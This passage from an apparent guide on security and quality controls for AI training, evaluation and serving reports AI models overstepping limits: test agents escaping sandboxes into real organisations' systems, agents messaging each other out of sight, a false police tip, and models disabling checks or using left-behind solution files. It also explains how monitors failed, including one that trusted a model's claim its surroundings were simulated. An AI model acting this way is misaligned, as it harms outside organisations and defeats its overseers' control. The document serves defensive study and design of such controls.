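3. The same program runs a quick test of the model, such as measuring how well it predicts a fixed set of texts, and holds back the checkpoint if the result is far from the previous one.
4. A signing service, whose key the training job can't reach, signs the hashes along with the name of the run, the step number and the hash of the previous checkpoint.
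5. When the run resumes, the loader refuses any checkpoint without a valid signature or with an unexpected step number.

Without the step number, someone could replace the latest checkpoint with an older one, whose signature would still be valid, and undo a week of safety training without being noticed.

A checkpoint with a valid signature may still contain wrong numbers if a faulty chip produced them. The quick test in step 3 catches gross damage but would probably miss a small error or a hidden trigger that an attacker inserted through the training data.

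### Fault or tampering?

A wrong number looks the same whether a faulty chip or an attacker produced it. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which attackers used Rowhammer, a technique that flips stored bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring ones, to corrupt a GPU's memory and badly reduce a model's accuracy. An engineer who saw only the flipped bits might replace the chip without checking for an attack.

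Investigators therefore have to look at where and when the errors occur.

| Finding | Likeliest cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Errors occur on one accelerator and stop when the work moves to another | Faulty chip | Retire it and recheck a sample of its recent work |
| Healthy chips give slightly different results when the order of addition changes | Rounding | None, if the difference is within the agreed limit |
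| A stored checkpoint no longer matches its signed hash | Faulty storage or tampering | Keep the altered file, resume from a verified copy, and check who could write to that storage |
| The signature is valid, but repeating that stretch of training gives different weights | A chip error before signing, altered data, a change in settings, or misuse of the signing key | Repeat on other chips, then compare data and settings with the log |
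| A server's firmware doesn't match the approved version | Tampering, or an update nobody recorded | Disconnect the server and look for an approved change |

Repeating a stretch of training is the most powerful of these checks, but it works only if the company fixed the data order, seeds, software and arithmetic in the original run. Otherwise rounding alone will make the weights differ, and the investigators will learn little. Repeating an hour of training on the whole cluster also ties up the whole cluster for about an hour, so most companies would save this check for a serious suspicion.

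The pattern of the damage can also help distinguish sabotage from a hardware fault. A failing disk usually corrupts a block of data regardless of its contents, while someone trying to change the model's behaviour has to alter the weights in a coordinated way and keep the file loadable. But a saboteur who only wants to waste the company's time and money can imitate a random fault, so random-looking damage doesn't rule out sabotage.

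Failures happen every day, so the security team can't investigate each one. A workable rule is to let the operations team handle errors that the hardware reports and that stay on one component. Anything involving a signed file, firmware, or several machines at once goes to security. The company should also decide in advance who may halt the run. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the cost of idle machines complicates this decision, and an engineer alone at 3 a.m. will probably let the run continue.

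### Signs that a control has failed

| Control | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Separate management network | A management controller answers a connection from a computing server |
| Firmware check at startup | A server joins the cluster without a recorded check |
| Clearing of accelerators | A test job reads a pattern that an earlier job left behind |
| Limit on checkpoint copies | A search of storage finds more copies than the rule allows, or one outside the approved locations |
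| Restricted access to checkpoints | An account outside the training team reads an amount of data close to the size of the model |
| Signed checkpoints | A run resumes from a file that has no entry in the signing log |
| Bandwidth limit | Outbound traffic exceeds the limit, or stays just below it for days when no job needs it |
| Chip screening | A large site goes for weeks without finding a bad chip |

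The last sign, a screening programme that never finds anything, is easy to overlook because it looks like good news. At a site where hardware fails every day, it most likely means that the programme has stopped working. A lack of logged errors can be misleading too. Guo and colleagues warn that servers without disks have nowhere to keep their records when the central logging service is down, so a night with no logged errors may only mean that the logs were not saved.

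The company can test its alarms by setting them off. It can try to load a checkpoint with one altered number, or have a colleague from another team try to copy a dummy file the size of the model. If nobody calls that colleague within an hour, the control has failed, even if every record shows it running.

To respond to a real alarm, staff need instructions they have already practised. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends separate plans for stolen weights, poisoned checkpoints and manipulated training data. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST intends to publish guidance on incidents involving training data, models and their infrastructure. For now, each company has to write its own plans. The plan for a poisoned checkpoint should name the last checkpoint the company trusts and the person who can order the run back to it, because going back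 may discard weeks of work.

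## Controls for evaluation pipelines

When a training run produces a candidate for release, the evaluation pipeline tests it. Researchers often run such pipelines informally, editing prompts, rerunning tests and keeping whatever files look useful. That works for exploring a model, but a pipeline whose results decide a release is a production system. If its grader has a bug, the company may release a dangerous model or hold back a good one, and probably nobody will notice, because they would use the same pipeline to check.

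To measure what a model can do, testers also often switch off the filters that protect the public version, and they do so before anyone knows how capable the model is. In April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide effort to harden its security, and it later moved about 150 product engineers onto security, reliability and privacy. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), this work missed evaluations, especially those that outside companies ran.

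Most production rules need to cover only the runs that count towards a decision, which limits the delays that researchers may object to. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a guide that nine countries and the EU produced together in July 2026, recommends labelling each run so that readers can tell a debugging run from a final test. Isolation needs to cover every run, because a model that escapes during a debugging run can do as much damage as one that escapes during the final test.

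### The guidance so far

NIST's draft AI 800-2 covers automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes its three parts: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST released the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, but has not yet issued a final version. The international guide builds on the draft and adds advice for outside evaluators who use existing tests.

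Both documents are voluntary, and both treat internet access mainly as a risk to the accuracy of scores. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports NIST's concern that a model might look up the answers online. The International Network likewise suggests disabling internet access to prevent cheating. The incidents of 2026 showed that a model under test can also threaten others on the internet. Those incidents involved agents, which the international guide mostly leaves to other documents.

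A second NIST draft, AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), describes a four-stage method for organisations to design custom assessments of an AI system's effects in real use. The organisation puts the system through "events" and applies "tools", which together produce data on "blocks" related to the concepts it wants to measure. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October. The method looks more useful to a hospital choosing a diagnostic assistant than to a developer deciding whether to release a checkpoint, though a developer could use its structure for a trial with users.

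### Write down the objective first

Before running a test that will inform a decision, the company should record what the decision is and exactly what the test measures. For example, the record might say "Decide whether the model needs extra safeguards, by measuring how often it can break into practice networks of a stated difficulty without human help." This is specific enough for people to dispute, while "Assess cyber risk" is too vague.

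Evaluators should choose safeguard settings and prompts to suit the test's objective. To measure the most a model can do, they should switch off its safeguards and try several prompts, since a poorly worded prompt can hide an ability. To learn what customers will experience, they should leave the safeguards on and use the product's own prompt. The International Network wants evaluators to record whether safeguards were on and to justify the choice.

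Automated grading can distort an evaluation's objective by drawing evaluators towards whatever a program can score easily. A company worried that its chatbot encourages lonely users to avoid their friends won't learn much from a multiple-choice test. According to Smith, NIST considers automated benchmarks best for structured, verifiable and stable tasks, and weaker for tasks that are subjective or involve people.

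This control requires the objective to be approved before the first final run, a practice researchers in other fields call preregistration. An assessor can verify it by comparing the two dates.

### Keep versions of everything that affects the score

A score depends on the model, prompts, questions, tools, settings and grader. If any of these changes without a record, nobody can tell whether a change in the score reflects a change in the model. The International Network recommends three-part version numbers, in which the first number changes with the design of the test, the second with additions or adjustments, and the third with bug fixes. Each run's record should also identify the exact code, the model version, the company serving it and all the settings.

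Testers may need different prompts for different models, since each model may perform best with its own, but they should always grade the answers in the same way. This is harder when the grader is itself a language model. Suppose the June model gave harmful answers to 1.2% of prompts and the September model to 0.8%, but the supplier updated the grader in August. Some of the improvement may come from a more lenient grader. The company can check by running the June answers through the new grader, but only if it saved those answers and not just the score.

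### Seal the test set

Questions can leak into a model's training data, as the opening section explained, but testers can also spoil a test set themselves. If they adjust a prompt until the score on 500 questions looks good, the prompt suits those 500 questions, and the score will probably be too high for new ones. The International Network calls this one of the commonest and most serious mistakes in the field. Its remedy is to divide the questions into three separate sets:

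- two to five questions for trying things out by hand
- 70% to 80% for tuning prompts and settings
- 20% to 30% for the final score, which nobody looks at during tuning

With 1,000 questions, that could leave 250 for the final test, fewer than the 299 runs without a failure needed to show a failure rate below 1%. A company with a strict pass criterion should therefore choose the size of the final test set first and tune on the remaining questions. The percentages are only a rule of thumb, and the guide itself puts more weight on absolute numbers.

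Sealing a test set means restricting access to named people, logging every time someone opens it, and keeping the answers off any machine that the model can search. An outside evaluator who sends sealed questions to a developer's servers gives the developer a copy, so the contract should require the developer to delete the questions and keep them out of training.

Developers can also have an outside body test their models on data it keeps private. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme, whose road map is dated 24 July (NIST, 2026), does this. Participation is voluntary. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, researchers can contribute datasets and learn how leading models perform on them, and developers can submit models. The programme starts with models that handle both images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and video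 for public safety. NIST will expand it in four phases and warns against drawing broad conclusions from early results, which come from few datasets. For now, a frontier developer can use the programme as an outside check on some ordinary abilities, but still needs its own sealed tests for dangerous ones.

### When the test environment was online

A sandbox, or isolated environment, is a set of machines intended to let a model run programs without affecting anything outside. In 2026, several developers discovered that their sandboxes were not isolated.

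Anthropic searched 141,006 past runs of its cybersecurity tests in July and found that its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to break into a practice computer and retrieve hidden information. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environment online. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company that ran the environment, knew this. In the most serious case, the model got into a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's production data. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case from the same supplier's tests, which the first search had missed.

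The same problem at Irregular affected other developers. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* reports that a Meta model entered another company's systems, and Irregular called the cause the "exact same evaluation-environment issue". Meta learned of the incident from Irregular, according to *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026), and OpenAI disclosed a case in an Irregular test the same week. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

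In a separate and more alarming case at OpenAI, models escaped from an environment that was supposed to be closed. They got into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot".

The cases Anthropic disclosed on 9 October were milder. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* lists unintended actions on real websites, including government sites. In one case, a model practising on randomly chosen web pages sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a homicide. The police system marked the tip as spam.

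| Case | When it began | When the developer found it | Controls that should have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | Configuration check, live monitoring |
| Anthropic, first three cases | April at the earliest | 24 July | Configuration check, live monitoring |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Unintended internet access by 26 May; Hugging Face's systems by 11 July | A team saw signs in late May; a security alert came on 19 July | Network isolation, live monitoring, stop procedure |
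| Anthropic, false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | Limits on submitting forms, live monitoring |

Detection therefore took up to seven months. The companies also could not count on the victims to notice, because the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the intrusions.

### The controls that were missing

**Network isolation.** Instructions in a prompt cannot cut a machine off from the network. Anthropic acknowledged in August that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to block all connections by default except the one to the model, and to keep the passwords for that connection outside the sandbox.

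The OpenAI case shows why blocking direct connections to the internet may not be enough. The test machines could reach an internal service for installing software, and that service could reach the internet. The models used this service to get online and to leave messages for each other, though they were supposed to work separately. A company should therefore list every service that a test machine can reach, and everything those services can reach in turn. It should also isolate the runs from each other, because a group of agents that share discoveries can do more than the single agent the test was meant to measure.

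**Configuration checks.** An exact test catches faults like Irregular's misconfiguration. Before each evaluation, a program inside the environment tries every route on the list to contact an outside server that the company controls. If any attempt succeeds, the evaluation does not start. Anthropic lists validating all internet access paths among the measures that could have prevented its incidents, and it now requires a configuration check before every evaluation. The check takes little effort and probably gives more protection for that effort than any other control in this section.

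The check also needs an owner. Anthropic attributed the original fault to a misunderstanding with its supplier. Responsibility was similarly unclear for the temporary store of weights, which neither the training team nor the serving team regarded as its own. One mistake at Irregular exposed three developers, so a popular testing company's certificate or good reputation is no reason to skip the check.

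**Limits that the model can follow.** None of the prompts in Anthropic's four cybersecurity cases stated which systems were in scope. The company now wants every prompt to list the permitted targets and actions, and to phrase limits as instructions. An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" still applies if the network is misconfigured. The statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false, and a model that believed it might mistake real systems for part of the exercise. In the Philadelphia case, the instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms.

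Testers should also check that each task has a solution within those limits. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test involved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. Some tests need unsolved problems because they are meant to find the limit of a model's ability. For these, testers can give the model an acceptable way to stop and report that it is stuck.

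**Live monitoring.** Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. Its first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A random 1% sample would have had a 6% chance of including any of them, so sampling is a poor way to find incidents this rare, though it is a reasonable way to estimate how often common events happen.

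Anthropic reports that the runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, which left plenty of time to intervene. Its new monitor checks each action before the model carries it out. If the model seems to be probing the sandbox or has unexpectedly gained internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Language-model monitors can make mistakes. When Anthropic tried its monitors on the past incidents, the live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but one set that reviews transcripts afterwards missed the most worrying case. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company's newer web tools blocked all the cases disclosed in October. That is encouraging, but the company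 already knew about those cases when it tested the tools. A sensible addition is a simple network alarm that goes off whenever a sealed environment contacts an outside address, because nothing written in a transcript can affect it.

One control is a procedure for stopping evaluations. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it found suspicious transcripts in a review. OpenAI was slower to act. One of its teams noticed unauthorised internet access and messages between agents in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand the significance of what the team had seen. Staff repaired the service and restarted the evaluations, and the agents found new ways out within days.

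The procedure should let anyone on the evaluation team stop a run, and require a named person from security to find out how the model got online before approving a restart. It should also specify whom to notify and how soon. Anthropic contacted the organisations described in its July report three days after identifying the incidents. In the Philadelphia case, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that the police were called nine days after the discovery and described the overall delay as "unacceptable".

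### Was the model or the environment to blame?

In July Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had been misinformed about their surroundings. By September it had revised that view, concluding that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. In a simulated version of the worst incident, the model responsible, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

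If the only fault was a bad configuration, checking the configuration would be enough. If the model will also look for a way around obstacles, the sandbox has to withstand a capable attacker, as OpenAI found. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its cases, so the configuration check, which is easier, comes first either way. But a company testing a strong agent should plan for both faults and have a security team attack the sandbox before running the agent in it.

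Isolating a test from the internet makes it less realistic. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own test, and the model again took unauthorised actions. In October Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards work, and moved some public tests offline or dropped them. It will learn less about how its models browse the web in the meantime, but that seems acceptable for models that run without their usual safeguards.

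### Keep complete logs

Investigating a bad result requires more than an average score. The International Network recommends keeping everything the model received and produced, its interactions with the environment, and a separate log of the grader's work. The grader's log can show whether a surprising score came from the grader misreading its instructions.

The incidents also suggest that each run's record should include the result of a network check, which would have let staff find the exposed runs with a simple query. Anthropic first searched the runs in which it believed Claude could have got online, which an AI agent helped to select. That search missed a set of transcripts from other runs that turned out to have had internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found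 no further cases as serious.

Companies also have to keep their logs long enough to find problems months later. Anthropic found the January case in August, so a company that deleted its transcripts after 90 days would never have found it. The logging system should sit outside the sandbox, so that it records the model's actions but the model cannot edit the entries.

### Separate training from grading

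The people who trained a model want it to pass. They may be perfectly honest and still decide that a failed test was unfair, or practise on questions a little too close to the real ones. Accountants deal with this by not letting the same person make a payment and approve it. For an evaluation pipeline, the equivalent rules might be:

- The training team sees the scores, but not the final questions or the grader's instructions.
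- The evaluation team cannot change the model, and its head does not report to the head of training.
- Dismissing a failed result or an alarm takes the agreement of someone whose launch does not depend on it.
- Nobody turns a test task into a training task without retiring it from the test set.

Anthropic's experience with training tasks supports the rule on dismissals. In spring 2026 it froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as being broken or having scoring that a model could cheat. It also found that human reviewers had in some cases dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed tasks in training for longer. Staff under pressure to release a model could easily dismiss warnings about evaluations in the same way.

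An outside evaluator adds independence. METR's agreement with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents runs for an initial eight weeks and gives METR access to a wide range of transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. Small companies that can't afford two teams could have an outsider hold the final test set and do the grading. But an independent evaluator may still run an insecure test environment, as Irregular did, so the developer still has to check the environment itself.

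### What a score can still get wrong

A company can operate all these controls and still measure the wrong thing.

**Contamination** can occur during a test as well as through training data. Models have found answers online, used solution files left in the test environment, and disabled the checks they were failing. The evaluation team should void the score of any run in which this happened and treat the behaviour as a separate finding. Automated scanners can search transcripts for cheating, provided people check a sample of the results.

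**Grader error** can raise or lower a score. The International Network suggests considering several graders or sets of instructions, in addition to checking the grader against human labels. When ordinary code can check an answer, such as a sum or a working program, it is usually the better grader because it gives the same result every time.

**The tested configuration may differ from the served one.** A hosting company may round the weights more coarsely or allow shorter inputs, and a bug in the serving software can make a good model look poor. The International Network suggests checking for such problems by comparing results on the exploratory set with the developer's published scores. That set has only two to five questions, which is far too few for this comparison. Even with five questions, a model whose accuracy had dropped from 90% to 70% would still get at least four right more than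 half the time. The larger tuning set would work much better.

**Models may suspect that they are being tested.** A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would score well and then misbehave in use. Evaluators can count how often a model states this suspicion and report the count with the score, but a model may suspect a test without stating it.

In Anthropic's incidents, the suspicion had the opposite effect. Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation and continued the attack. Whenever the newer models took harmful actions in the replication, they had first correctly described their environment as simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the 30% figure implies for real systems. Evaluators can remove obvious clues, for example by building tests from real requests, but they can't tell from a transcript alone what the model would have done if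 it had thought the consequences were real.

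## Controls for serving systems and for changes to them

After a model passes its evaluation, the serving system lets unknown users send it any input. Engineers also keep changing the prompts, filters and software around the model. The serving system therefore needs controls on each request and each change.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot why a card payment failed. The bank's application sends the question, the system prompt and the conversation so far to the model developer's AI gateway.

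The gateway checks the key that identifies the bank, then the bank's usage. It should limit tokens as well as requests, because an attacker can slow the service for everyone with a few inputs that need a lot of computation. Guo and Tomlinson list authentication, configuration and keeping track of every endpoint as the main weak points, as in ordinary gateways.

AI gateways also can't check permission for records that a request doesn't specify. In ordinary banking software, the request specifies the account, so the software can check whether the customer may see it. A customer using the chatbot only asks why a payment failed, and the model selects which records to fetch. The permission check therefore has to happen when the model calls the tool that reads accounts.

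An input filter then checks for attacks and forbidden requests, and the gateway sends the question to a server that may also handle other companies' requests. These companies, called tenants, must not see each other's data, but shared caches can leak it in a way that is easy to miss. If tenants share a prefix cache, which reuses computation for prompts that start the same way, an attacker can test a guess at the start of another company's prompt by checking whether the answer arrives sooner. Giving each tenant a separate cache prevents this but is somewhat slower.

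The model calls a tool to get the customer's recent payments. The tool should use that customer's permissions, not the chatbot's. An output filter checks the answer before the bank receives it.

| Control | Test | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Only valid keys work | Send a request with a cancelled key | Exact |
| Limits on requests and tokens | Go one over each limit | Exact |
| Detection of customers who are copying the model | Mix simulated copying into ordinary traffic and count what the detector misses | Statistical |
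| Input and output filters | Measure what they miss and what they block wrongly | Statistical |
| No request bypasses the filters | Switch a filter off; the gateway must refuse requests | Exact |
| Tenant separation | Try to read one test account's data from another | Exact, but timing leaks need many measurements |
| Limits on tools | Call the tool directly with another customer's account number | Exact |
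| Complete logs | Send 1,000 numbered requests and count the entries | Exact |

If the company's own AI agents call the model from inside the data centre, they should go through a gateway too. Otherwise their requests will bypass most of these controls.

Logging is hard because the security team needs the text of requests and customers want it kept private. A reasonable compromise is to record the account, time, token count, server and filter decisions for every request, and to keep the text encrypted for a shorter period. Staff can open the text only for a recorded reason. Programs can also search it and report only totals, so engineers can count how often a fault occurs without reading anyone's conversation.

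### What counts as a change

A change is anything that could alter how the system answers a given request or the safeguards around it. The definition has to be this broad because small edits can cause serious damage.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding tool in spring 2026, none of which touched the model's weights:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten waiting times. Users complained that the tool seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
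- On 26 March, engineers released code to delete old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so the model kept forgetting why it was doing things. They fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, they added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but a broader set of evaluations later included one with a 3% drop. They removed the line on 20 April.

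A change policy limited to "new model versions" would not have covered any of the three. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the tool's system prompt.

The tests should depend on the type of change:

| Change | Tests before release |
|---|---|
| Weights | The full evaluation, including dangerous capabilities and refusals |
| System prompt or default settings | Quality and refusals on every model that uses them |
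| Filter | Misses and false alarms, with the model and filter together |
| Number format, kernel or compiler | Token probabilities on a fixed text, compared with the old version's; then quality |
| Driver or hardware | The same tests, on each type of chip |
| Routing | An exact check that each type of request reaches the right servers; then quality on each group of servers |

The Cloud Security Alliance advises model developers to keep "functional baselines", which are sample prompts with their expected outputs, and to test each update against them. For a chatbot, requiring an exact match would flag harmless changes in wording almost every time. Developers can require exact matches where the format is fixed, as in a call to a payment tool, and use a grading rule with a minimum pass rate for other outputs.

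### A release procedure

1. The engineer files a change request. The Cloud Security Alliance wants it to contain version information, test evidence, a risk assessment and a rollback plan. It should also state which answers the engineer expects to change.
2. The evaluation team runs the tests for that type of change, using pass criteria it set beforehand.
3. A named person who didn't write the change approves it. If a tester objects, the approver has to answer the objection in writing.
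4. The serving team gives the new version to about 1% of users, chosen at random and spread over every type of hardware. A similar group stays on the old version for comparison.
5. The share grows in steps, for example to 10%, 50% and 100%, with a wait at each step. The wait should be long enough for slow problems to appear, such as one that affects only sessions left idle for an hour.
6. The old version stays ready to run until the new one has served everyone for a week or so.

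The team should write the stopping rule before step 4. A single breach of an exact control, such as one tenant seeing another's data, should stop the release immediately. For rates, such as complaints or filter alarms, the rule should set the largest acceptable difference between the two groups and when staff will check it. The permitted risk of error has to cover all those checks together, as it does for repeated tests. The engineer on duty should be able to stop a release without asking anyone.

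For rollback, the Cloud Security Alliance recommends saving the weights, settings and environment before every change, and testing the restored version before users get it. This test matters because the old version may lack a later security fix. In its guidance for application providers, the alliance suggests that companies building on someone else's model practise by temporarily disconnecting the AI service to see whether the product still works in a simpler form.

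Emergency changes need a faster approval process. An engineer who has to change a filter at night to stop an attack can make the change first and get approval within a fixed time afterwards. If the company doesn't enforce that deadline, staff will probably start using the emergency process for ordinary changes.

### Recording a version so that someone can rebuild it

If a customer complains in June about an answer from March, staff need to know what was running in March and be able to run it again. For each served version, the company should keep a signed list, often called a manifest, of:

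- hashes of the weights as loaded, the tokenizer, the system prompt and the filters
- default settings, including temperature, reasoning effort and how the software shortens long conversations
- the number format, serving engine, kernels, compiler options and drivers
- the type and number of chips, and how they divide up the model
- the routing rules and feature flags, which are switches that turn on a piece of code for some users

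Each entry in the request log then needs only the manifest's hash, the server's name and the random seed. The company should also store copies of the software itself, since a version number is of little use if the supplier has deleted that version.

Feature flags can make it impossible to test every configuration of a serving system, since sixty on/off flags allow more than 10¹⁸ combinations. When OpenAI investigated complaints about its coding agent Codex in October 2025, one of its first steps was to remove over 60 flags. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team was removing 80 more.

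Every few months, someone who didn't build the old version should test the record by trying to rebuild that version from the manifest and comparing its token probabilities on a fixed text with saved ones. A match shows that the company can recover the system, but not necessarily that it can reproduce a particular answer. Exact replay also requires deterministic serving, which is slower. Once the company scraps the old chips, it can compare only rates, not individual answers.

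### Three faults that looked like noise: Anthropic, 2025

In early August 2025, users began complaining that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic at first couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults.

| Fault | Start | Extent | Fix |
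|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer ones | 5 August | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August | Released on 4 September; on all platforms by 18 September |
| A wrong setting on Google's TPU chips occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable | 25 August | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September | Rolled back on 2 September |
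| New code for choosing tokens triggered a compiler bug that could drop the likeliest token | 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both) | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

A routine load-balancing change on 29 August worsened the routing fault. About 30% of Claude Code users active during the fault had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so some users got a series of bad answers while others noticed nothing. The TPU fault was easier to recognise because it sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

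An earlier workaround had hidden the compiler bug. Engineers added the workaround in December 2024, after finding that the software sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature 0. In August they fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed the deeper bug. That bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and its behaviour changed when engineers switched on their debugging tools.

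Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety tests and tried its changes on small groups first. It says the damage was hard to detect because its evaluations were noisy and Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Its privacy rules also kept engineers from reading many of the conversations they needed.

The missing control was continuous quality testing on the production servers, with separate results for each group of servers. If the routing fault lowered accuracy from 90% to 70% on the 0.8% of requests it affected, overall accuracy would have fallen by only 0.16 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, Anthropic would have needed about 555,000 graded answers from before the fault and as many from after it. Comparing the servers that received misrouted requests with the correct servers would have taken about 60 graded answers from each group.

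Anthropic committed to running quality evaluations continuously on production systems. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software, added a release test for out-of-place characters, and replaced the approximate method of choosing tokens with an exact but slightly less efficient one. These changes suited the faults well, but they did not prevent the Claude Code problems of the following spring, which arose in the product around the model.

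### Good scores for a bad update: OpenAI, 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the harm and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because staff wanted to avoid causing new problems.

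According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update's behavioural evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk and were researching related problems. It gave the positive results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

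More test users would probably not have helped. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI then judged the result by users' ratings and preferences. A model that has learned to please users will do well on such a test, however many users take part. A company should therefore avoid using the same signal to train a model and to approve it, or at least require a second measure that could contradict it.

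The missing control was a sycophancy evaluation that could block a release. OpenAI has since added sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also promised to treat behavioural problems, including those of personality and deception, as reasons to stop a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the other metrics look good. This gives more power to testers, whose judgements nobody can reproduce exactly and who will sometimes delay a good model. That tradeoff seems right for a product that many people were using for personal advice.

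### Checking that a provider serves the model it names

A bank that rents an open-weight model from a hosting company can't hash the files on the host's servers. The host could save money by sending one request in ten to a cheaper model, and no single answer would prove it. The bank also can't just compare answers with its own copy of the model, because honest hosts use different temperatures, hidden system prompts and other settings.

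*API-TAIL* is a method for this situation that needs only the host's text and a copy of the claimed model. The auditor feeds each answer through its own copy and calculates how surprising the answer is:

$$z(T)=\frac{\sum_t\left(s_t(T)-H_t(T)\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2(T)}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprise of the token at position $t$, $H_t$ is the average surprise the model predicts there, $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of that surprise, and $T$ is the temperature. An honest host's settings tend to shift the scores of all its answers together. The auditor therefore chooses the temperature that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. A count above a set limit suggests a second model. The auditor sets that limit by running the real model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

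On 26 honest endpoints, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers, 200 requests were enough to detect it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, with API charges below $0.16. But in one setting, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model, the method never detected it, even with 400 requests. At a false alarm rate of 6.9%, a bank that audited an honest host every month would have about a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so an alarm is a reason to repeat the audit before accusing anyone.

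An auditor can check a host's answers much more precisely if the host cooperates. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the host and the auditor use the same random seed. The auditor feeds the host's answer through its own copy of the model and works out which token the seed should have selected at each position. When the host is honest, more than 98% of tokens match, and rounding accounts for most of the mismatches. If the host has secretly compressed the weights to 4 bits per number, the auditor can detect it almost every time from 300 tokens.

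The auditor still has to decide how much mismatch to allow, and does so by pooling results from every configuration it considers acceptable. The more configurations it includes, the harder it is to detect other changes. When Karvonen and colleagues included two types of GPU, a temperature change from 1.0 to 1.1 became hard to detect on one model. Cryptographic proofs would avoid this judgement, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system that would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, after 23 days of preparation.

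Some developers supply tests for companies that host their models. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi, found widespread differences between its own service and other companies' versions of its models. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a tool that detects these differences by checking the host's settings and then running five benchmarks. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. In *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, OpenAI offers a quicker compatibility test for its open-weight models, but warns that passing it doesn't guarantee full accuracy.

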